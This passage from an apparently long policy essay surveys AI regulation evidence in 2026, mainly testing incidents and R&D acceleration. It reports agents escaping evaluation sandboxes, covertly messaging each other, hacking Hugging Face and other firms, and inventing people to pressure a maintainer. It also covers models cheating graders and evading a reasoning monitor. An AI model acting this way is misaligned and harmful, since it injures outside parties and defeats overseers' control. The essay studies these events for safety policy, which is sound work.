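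Developers see the findings first, so testing is better at improving a company's safeguards than at improving laws. In Christiano's terms, testing shortens the delay k when the correction is a change to a filter, but does little to shorten it when a legislature has to pass an amendment.

Even the private tests can be unfinished when a model is released. AISI had limited time with Astra and could not complete its tests of how well the model evades monitors during long tasks. No rule required OpenAI to wait for those tests. It released Astra and published AISI's caveats.

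Accidents can interrupt testing as well. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people, and paused its highest-risk hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it could resume most testing only around October 1, after it had restricted internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, during that pause, and Irregular ran the outside tests of its hacking ability that appear in the system card.

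The pause served as a rehearsal, since AISI found a fault in its methods and corrected it within about two months. But it also shows how little public capacity there is for this work, because one accident at one institute stopped the most important government hacking tests with public results just as a much more dangerous model arrived.

Testing before release also comes too late for dangers that arise during development. AISI wrote in October that risks were now emerging while companies were still developing their models, and that progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing those risks. If a model breaks into a company's systems during training, government testers probably won't have seen it yet. AISI's response is to work with the companies on good practice for development, which might later become the basis of formal standards.

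Such standards take time to write. NIST is accepting comments until February 22, 2027 on draft guidance for uplift studies, so the final version will come even later. RAND and OpenAI were already running such studies in 2023 and 2024. The hacking framework was completed only about two months after the president's order, which suggests that governments can move quickly when they ask companies to volunteer, but they have yet to show that they can do so with a binding rule.

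## Incidents and misuse outside the laboratory

Before AISI tested GPT-6 Astra on a simulated internet, other models had attacked companies and people on the real internet during tests of their hacking ability, although nobody had told them to attack outsiders. Criminals and spies have also used AI models to attack people.

Testing incidents and misuse are different kinds of evidence about the low-stakes window. Testing incidents show that models may harm outsiders even when nobody wants them to. In misuse cases, people get models to do harmful things despite their safeguards.

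### Models that exceeded their tests

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On July 16, 2026, it announced that an intruder had broken into some of the computers behind its live service. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company attributed the whole attack to an autonomous AI system but did not know whose it was. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer the next day to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible.

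OpenAI had been testing several models, with reduced safeguards, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company meant each agent (a copy of a model acting through software tools) to work alone and without the internet. Instead, the agents found ways to leave each other messages, get online and look for answers. Some inferred that Hugging Face might have them. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

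Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and took passwords and some internal data. OpenAI calculated that the agents took less than 13 hours to get from one small foothold to administrator-level access on several groups of machines. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and data that its users download. Such tampering could have spread the damage much further. By July 19, agents had also taken control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers.

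The break-in did not improve the models' scores. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's grading software would also check how they had found it.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On June 27, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on July 7, and the agents were back online the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. The alert that exposed the agents came on July 19, eight days after they first ran code at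 Hugging Face and 54 days after agents first got online without permission.

AISI had its own accident within a week. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into an open-source project and invented several people to press a real maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, although some of the less serious actions had a limited effect on the outside world.

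AISI stopped every run within about an hour of the alert on July 28. But the first of these actions had happened up to three days earlier, and the alert came from general network security because AISI had no real-time monitoring for that test. The institute admitted that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on vigilant people rather than any technical barrier.

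OpenAI's public statement on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs turned up three break-ins within two days. All three happened in tests built by Irregular, the outside company that later tested Astra. In August, Anthropic discovered a fourth break-in in records that this review had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and says it found no other case as serious.

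| Tester and model | When it happened | What the model did to outsiders | When the tester noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Took private data, code and passwords from Hugging Face | July 19 |
| AISI: mainly Mythos 5 | July 25–28, 2026 | Tried to plant harmful code and deceive a maintainer | July 28 |
| Anthropic: early version of Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | August |
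| Anthropic: Opus 4.7 | April to July 2026 | Downloaded a company's user data and deleted records | July 24 |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5 | April to July 2026 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 systems, then entered a security company's database | July 24 |
| Anthropic: research model | April to July 2026 | Broke into a company's systems, then stopped | July 24 |

Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

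The victims were often no better than the testers at noticing the break-ins. Hugging Face caught its intruder within days. But of the three organizations identified in Anthropic's July review, Anthropic could at first reach only two, and neither had detected anything. Without that review, these break-ins might never have been discovered. Other testers may have had similar incidents that they have not found.

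### Were the tests to blame?

The tests were faulty. Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left them online. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and in some runs a mistake in its instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI had given its agents many problems that may have been impossible. Of the 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the problems agents discussed in their messages during the incident.

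The testers had also switched off safeguards that protect the public versions of these models, to find out what the models can do at their most capable. Anthropic later checked its three July cases and found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all of them. OpenAI says the protections on its commercial products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe.

Anthropic itself gave roughly this explanation in July. It judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models to behave as intended (a harness is the software that runs a model during a test). In its view, the models attacked real systems because they reasonably believed those systems were part of the exercise.

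Anthropic revised its view of the incident in September. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic tested how much this belief mattered by restarting the model partway through the incident with altered evidence. When the evidence pointed more clearly to the real internet, the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it carried on much as before and stopped only when given unmistakable proof. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the rest of the task, were much more likely to recognize it as real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever would let it continue. It also regretted relying so heavily in July on what the model said it believed.

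Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company, assumed without checking that the company was part of the exercise, and attacked it. The research model stopped once it identified its target as real. But when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the same run, it usually kept attacking, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

AISI's researchers reached a similar conclusion about their own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found the same problem in other companies' models, though it was most pronounced in Mythos 5. A model in a simulation may say an attack would harm real people but still suspect that nobody is at risk, so these experiments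 cannot show exactly what it would do to real people. However, the original incident did involve real people, and the model behaved in much the same way.

Some of OpenAI's agents also expressed doubts about their actions. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but still identified it as a way to reach its goal. Another hesitated to run unauthorized code there, and a different agent told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline.

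Faulty tests therefore explain how the models reached outsiders, but not fully why the models attacked them. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation. After the events of July, that seems right, including for Astra's attacks in AISI's later simulation.

Newer models appear to behave better. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement in a few months, though 30% would be alarming on the real internet. Anthropic is cautious about both figures because the newer models always said, correctly in this case, that they were in a simulation before doing harm.

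The argument about missing safeguards shows that customers using the public versions were fairly safe, but developers routinely run models without those safeguards inside their own networks. Two of the models that broke into real systems were research models that no customer could use, so a law that applies only when a company releases a model would not have covered them.

### Near misses or a rehearsal that worked?

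Judged by the harm done, the summer of 2026 was a fairly good rehearsal. The models stole some data and deleted some records, but nobody appears to have been hurt. The testers found out, told the victims they could reach, published unusually frank accounts and changed how they work. OpenAI's disclosure led directly to Anthropic's, and OpenAI paused part of its training. While its riskiest tests were paused, AISI strengthened its defenses with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and its September assessment describe stricter monitoring and new requirements for outside firms that test its models without hacking safeguards. Anthropic also gave METR broad access to investigate the four break-ins independently.

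However, OpenAI and AISI were slow to apply some of the lessons. OpenAI's repairs in early July kept its agents offline for only about a day after testing resumed, partly because the leaders in charge of the response did not know how the agents had been communicating. AISI's accident began four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed its own, and two days after Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests as a precaution. AISI still had internet access switched on, and nobody was watching the test live. It later acknowledged that it had once judged this risk acceptable and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. AISI's job is to follow these dangers, and it could not apply a public warning within four days, so we should not expect legislators to do so.

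OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". That seems fair, though it would be an exaggeration to call it a near-catastrophe. The agents were looking for answers to a test, and there is no sign that they tried to destroy anything at Hugging Face. Worryingly, their narrow aim limited the damage more than OpenAI's containment did. An attacker with the same access and worse intentions could presumably have done far more harm, for instance by altering software that other companies download.

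Severe harm, or a narrow escape from it, would be the third sign that the low-stakes window is closing. The 2026 incidents fall short of that, though AISI's case came closer to real damage than its harmless outcome suggests. In Christiano's terms, the harm from each failure (ρ) was small, but the delay before anyone corrected it (k) was often long. If testers take eight days or seven months to notice a failure, agents that can spread through a company's systems in 13 hours will finish long before anyone notices them.

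Better monitoring should shorten the delay. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behavior in its incidents. But another new monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because it too accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. AISI (2026) sensibly concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

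### People who misused models

The best-known case of deliberate misuse came earlier. Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of important decisions. The company noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated for ten days and banned the accounts as it identified them.

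Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the spies had to check its results. Anthropic published few of the technical details other security teams would need to confirm its account. But the campaign is still evidence for the second sign, people using a dangerous ability without effective safeguards, because the group got past Claude's safeguards for long enough to break into several organizations.

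In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers and emergency services, and had demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Victims can recover from crimes like these, though not without losses. Criminals were committing them long before chatbots existed, but AI seems to have allowed one person to do what might previously have taken a team.

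The evidence on biological weapons is much thinner. In September 2026, Anthropic reported blocking accounts whose use of its models could have supported work on such weapons. Such use is far short of an attempted attack, and we cannot tell from the blocked accounts whether the users had the skill to succeed or whether they moved to another model.

It is hard to say how much AI has changed real attacks overall. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025) that AI would almost certainly make parts of hacking more effective and efficient, but that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out something very close to such an attack. This was an accident and took far more computing power than most criminals could afford, so the forecast may still prove right about criminals, though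 with less margin than governments might have hoped.

Counting public reports would not settle the matter either, because they probably miss many cases of misuse and may wrongly include some accidents. A developer can see misuse only on its own service, and victims usually cannot tell which model an attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all. Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 of its intruder's actions and still could not identify the model. If OpenAI had not traced the attack to itself, the incident might have been counted as a crime by unknown hackers.

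AI also helps defenders, which a count of attacks would leave out. Hugging Face detected the break-in partly with AI and used AI to reconstruct it in hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards, which were meant to hinder attackers, blocked the evidence because it contained real attack code. The company had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers instead.

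According to the public record, AI has helped people commit serious but familiar crimes, but no one appears to have used it to cause mass deaths or lasting damage to a country's infrastructure. This is the best evidence that stakes are still low, though how strong it is remains an open question.

### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

In a simple model, AI-related catastrophes occur randomly and independently at a constant average rate of λ per year, so the probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). No catastrophe occurred in the 18 months after Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, so T is 1.5.

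We take the highest rate reasonably compatible with this record to be the λ at which a quiet period has only a 5% chance. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, λT must be about 3, so the 95% upper bound is λ = 3 / 1.5 = 2 catastrophes per year. A world with that rate would not be low-stakes, yet about one in twenty 18-month periods in it would be as quiet as ours has been.

Lower rates fit the record more comfortably, and most of them are still frightening:

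| Assumed average rate | Chance of no catastrophe in 18 months |
|---|---|
| Two a year | 5% |
| One a year | 22% |
| One every two years | 47% |
| One every ten years | 86% |

Anyone who expected a catastrophe every two months was almost certainly wrong, because at that rate the chance of 18 quiet months would have been about one in 8,000. But the record is hardly enough to base a law on, because it barely helps us choose between the rates that people actually argue about. Someone who began by thinking that one catastrophe every two years and one every ten years were equally likely rates should now put the probability of the lower rate at about 65%, up from 50%.

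Assuming a constant rate also makes the record look more reassuring than it is. Most of those 18 months passed before anyone had released a model like Astra. A year without disaster from weaker models is little evidence about stronger ones, so the observation period more or less restarts whenever a much more capable model appears. If we count only the three months from Astra's release to early December 2026, the upper bound rises to 3 / 0.25 = 12 a year.

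We could in principle learn more from smaller incidents, because there are more of them. None of the six testing incidents in the table above led to a catastrophe. If they were independent and typical, the 95% upper bound on the chance that such an incident turns catastrophic would be about 39%, because at that rate six harmless outcomes in a row would have about a 5% chance. The true figure is surely much lower, but we know that from the details of the incidents, such as what the agents were after and how far they got, not from their number. We also shouldn't treat the six as independent, because the same company built the tests in which four of them occurred.

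Waiting longer would lower the upper bound only slowly. To get it down to one catastrophe per decade by this method alone, we would need thirty years in which no catastrophe occurred and the models became no more dangerous.

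## Measurements of the pace of progress and of AI-assisted AI research

The faster AI models improve, the sooner a record without major incidents, a trial or a test becomes outdated, and the less time legislators have to act on it.

The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress is the *time horizon*, which the evaluation group METR introduced in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to do it, so a model with a two-hour time horizon might finish a two-hour task in half an hour.

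### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security. For most tasks, it sets the task's length to the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. (The geometric mean of two hours and eight hours is four hours, while the ordinary average is five.) A model then attempts each task six times, using software that lets it take many steps, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length.

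In a simple version of this curve, the chance P of completing a task that takes a person time t is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the time horizon and b sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50% for any b. Suppose a model has a time horizon of two hours and b is 1 (both figures are invented). It should complete 80% of half-hour tasks, since 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and 20% of eight-hour tasks, since 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2.

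GPT-5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people about two hours and 17 minutes (its time horizon), but its reliability varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker whose task was in the first group could rely on the model to complete it.

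METR's time-horizon measure uses tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score, and most real work has neither. The human experts also started without background knowledge of the task, so a two-hour task is one that a newly hired freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. A model with an eight-hour time horizon therefore cannot do a typical employee's day of work.

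The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than any single time horizon. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting levels. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for errors in its figures for how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the time horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if METR's figures were off by as much as individual people's times differ from one another.

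If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, a possibility that remains untested, those tasks would look shorter than they are. METR would then underestimate the newest models' time horizons, and the true growth would be faster than its figures suggest.

### Doubling times

METR first estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024. Britain's AISI found in its December 2025 trends report that time horizons on hacking tasks were doubling about every eight months. It treated this doubling time as an upper bound, so hacking ability may have been growing faster.

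Most estimates of the doubling time made in 2026 are shorter. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for the chart METR used until November. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from February, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

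Even small differences in doubling time compound quickly. The growth factor over a year is two raised to the power of 12 divided by the doubling time in months. An eight-month doubling time gives 2^1.5, or growth of about 2.8 times per year.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in task length over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly programming tasks, 2019–2024 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Hacking tasks, up to late 2025 | 8 months or less | At least 2.8 times |
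| METR's chart before November 2026 | About 4 months | 8 times |
| Fast end of the 2026 estimates | 105 days | 11 times |

A model family that began with one-hour tasks would reach eight-hour tasks after two years at the AISI rate. With a doubling every 105 days, it would reach tasks of about 124 hours, or three working weeks, in the same period.

*METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning and cannot keep doing so at the same rate once it takes up a large share of their computing power. The acceleration does not seem to be limited to METR's tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted data that had not been used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.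 Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

By early 2026 the models were also becoming too capable for the test to measure well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, describes her January forecast that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest, at about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

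In May, METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

These intervals are wide because METR had few very long tasks and had estimated, rather than measured, how long people needed for many of them. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% lies beyond the data, and METR has to extrapolate. The upper end of the interval for Mythos Preview is about 6.5 times the lower end, or 2.7 doublings, which is about nine months of progress even at 105 days per doubling. METR could tell that the model was very capable, but not whether it was ahead of or behind the trend.

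### Less time between thresholds

Time horizons help show how much time may pass between one capability threshold and the next, though they do not measure danger directly. Suppose models have just reached one threshold, and to reach the next they must handle tasks 16 times as long (an invented figure), which is four doublings. At eight months per doubling, regulators would have 32 months to see how their rules worked before models reached the second threshold. At 105 days per doubling, they would have about 14 months. If AI then made AI research twice as fast, they would have about seven months.

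Anthropic took more than two years to get from the first version of its safety policy to the third, so a company, and perhaps a legislature, could plausibly correct a bad rule in 32 months. Seven months would be shorter than the time between the first session of Active Site's laboratory trial and the publication of its results. In Christiano's terms, faster research increases k even if legislators don't slow down.

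AI research also differs from other fields in that its results speed up further research. A better model helps researchers build the next one sooner, and the next one may help them more. Doubling research speed once would halve the time between later thresholds. If research kept accelerating, each gap would be shorter than the one before, so experience of one gap would be a poor guide to the next.

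AI could also speed up some of the work that keeps people safe, such as finding flaws in software or testing new models, though it would speed up legislation less.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was already accelerating research there. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held some fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyze data. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*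 that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty is large, and METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The estimate relies on an index that combines many benchmarks. Any one benchmark is useful only for a while, because very weak models all score near zero and very strong ones near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines different benchmarks statistically. If an older model does well on an easy test and badly on a hard one, and a newer model does well on the hard one, the overlap makes it possible to place both models on one scale. Anthropic has its own version of this index. METR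 estimated that scores on that version had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In about one year, Anthropic had therefore made nearly two years' worth of progress at its earlier pace.

The confidence interval does not cover every source of uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, for which it offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make the lower figure misleading. At 1.4 times the earlier rate, a 14-month gap between thresholds would shrink to ten months instead of seven.

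METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Assigning AI 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives this figure (2^0.8 is about 1.74), while assigning it 80% of the extra speed gives 1.8. The forecasters then based much bolder predictions on the 1.7 figure, which depends on METR's guess.

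METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats this as one of the central findings ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help). The finding deserves less weight, because a bottleneck may not be visible until a company reaches it, and METR could not publish details about bottlenecks.

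Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this was "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." It also removed key intermediate measurements and estimates of progress in algorithms. METR could publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing.

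Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a detailed account of what makes research faster would help any competitor. But withholding it causes difficulty for anyone writing rules, because the public, as METR acknowledged, has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal. METR and Anthropic's researchers had the full evidence and were still often unsure how to interpret it, so the missing pages might not settle the question.

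METR disclosed other weaknesses too. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that companies might give it less access in future if it criticized their redactions. Its estimate is the best outside evidence available, and these weaknesses don't make it wrong, but it still depended on the goodwill of the company under study.

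### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic has changed how it judges this danger as its models have improved. One threshold in its 2025 policy was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Its February 2026 Risk Report argued that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026) objected that AI might substantially accelerate AI research, and so add to the danger, long before it could fully automate the work.

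In its second Risk Report, in August 2026, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would otherwise be, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, though ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observed that it did so with noticeably less conviction than before.

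*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's comparison of the public report with the private version, which was less reassuring. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

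Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public statement was not false. But the public learned only that the threshold had not been reached, not how small the difference was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it called the "early warning threshold".

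On November 10, Anthropic changed its answer, saying in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Under the policy, the threshold covers both observed and expected acceleration. Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

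The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released the same month, did not find that the model had crossed the threshold. This is compatible with the filing, because a system card covers what one model can do, while a company's pace depends on all its models, staff and computers. The filing also took future models into account. METR's figures are also consistent with both statements, because an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 or 1.8 is close to a doubling but short of it.

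This decision came even further ahead of the danger than Anthropic's use of ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, because it rested partly on models the company had not yet built. The acceleration could come later or not at all. Acting on a forecast makes sense for this danger in particular, because once research has doubled in speed, a company has half as much time to prepare for whatever comes next.

Some suspicion is reasonable because investors may have welcomed the news that progress was accelerating. But a company can face legal penalties for misleading statements in such a filing, and in August, while preparing to go public, Anthropic had chosen the more modest of two defensible descriptions.

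### Surveys and lines of code

For its February report, Anthropic surveyed researchers about whether AI makes them faster. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the wording could have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

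People are also poor judges of their own speed. In an early 2025 experiment by METR, experienced software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In November 2025, wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong, cited this work as a reason to doubt the median twofold speed-up that the heaviest AI users at Anthropic had reported for themselves.

The 19% figure is now out of date. METR (2026) reported in February that AI was probably making developers faster than it had a year before, and its raw results showed some sign of this. But it called the new data very weak evidence for the size of the change. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have affected who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. In May, METR (2026) described surveys as "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence,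 since they are cheap and can address some questions that other methods cannot.

Counting code avoids the problem of self-assessment but doesn't directly measure research productivity. Anthropic said that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argued that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive, even if AI helped only with the coding. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on other work, and each unit of research needed a fixed amount of both. If coding became instantaneous, they could do at most twice as much research, which would need only twice as much code. Since they produced eight times as much, other work cannot have limited them that strictly.

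The argument depends on the extra code being as useful as the old code. A reader of Kwa's essay replied that easier coding had let their team test more product ideas, but that the team found good ones about as often as before. Other METR researchers also disagreed with Kwa's assumptions. An eightfold increase in code is good evidence that AI has changed how Anthropic works, but much weaker evidence of how much its research has sped up.

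METR's November estimate mostly avoids these difficulties because it starts from the models' scores instead of the researchers' output. But scores are less useful when the tests are too easy, and ai.rud.is reported that Anthropic's best tests of AI research ability had become too easy by August. Nine months earlier, wunan had pointed to the same problem. Without a test that can show that a new model is below a threshold, a company has to rely on staff opinion, indirect signs such as the volume of code, or forecasts.

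Tests that are too easy generally hide progress, because two models with nearly perfect scores may differ greatly in ability. The concern that the tests are too easy is therefore not a reason to think METR overestimated the acceleration.

### Tasks that a computer cannot check

A more serious reason to doubt that overall AI progress has doubled in speed is that the evidence comes mainly from tasks with clear answers. Developers can use reinforcement learning to improve a model on such tasks because a computer can automatically check each attempt and reward successes. This is more difficult when success is hard to define or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on November 10, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended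 tasks.

On November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time horizon chart with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, progress on some abilities continued exponentially, but models remained weaker at work requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results, but said much more work was needed.

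The failure to design a useful test matters because designing tests is part of AI research. It suggests that people still supply something the models cannot, which fits METR's finding at Anthropic that AI was not yet making major contributions on its own. METR's estimate of a doubling applied only to well-specified tasks, and METR described the link to wider abilities as uncertain.

Longer and more open-ended tasks are also much harder to use for measurement. METR can hardly pay many experts to attempt a task that takes several weeks, so it has to estimate how long it would take. If a task has no single right answer, people have to grade the results, and they may disagree. The update's title says that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Even with its older tasks, METR needs at least a week or two to run an evaluation, a noticeable share of a 105-day doubling time.

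The gap between checkable and open-ended work reduces some dangers more than others. Rapid progress on checkable tasks is directly relevant to hacking, since a computer can test whether an exploit works, but it is weaker evidence about biological weapons. AI research includes both kinds of work. A computer can test whether a change makes training more efficient, but people still have to decide which questions are worth a year of work.

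## The spread of restricted capabilities to open models

When a developer finds that a model has a dangerous ability, the public is not yet exposed to it. An attacker who cannot defeat the safeguards or steal the model has to wait for an equally capable open-weight one. The *open-model lag* is the time from when a capability first appears in a restricted model to when it first appears in an open-weight one.

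### How well safeguards hold

Refusals, filters, account monitoring and vetted access can all hinder an attacker. But someone who steals the weights avoids the filters, monitoring and vetting, and can cheaply remove the refusals, so all these measures depend on how well the company protects the weights from theft.

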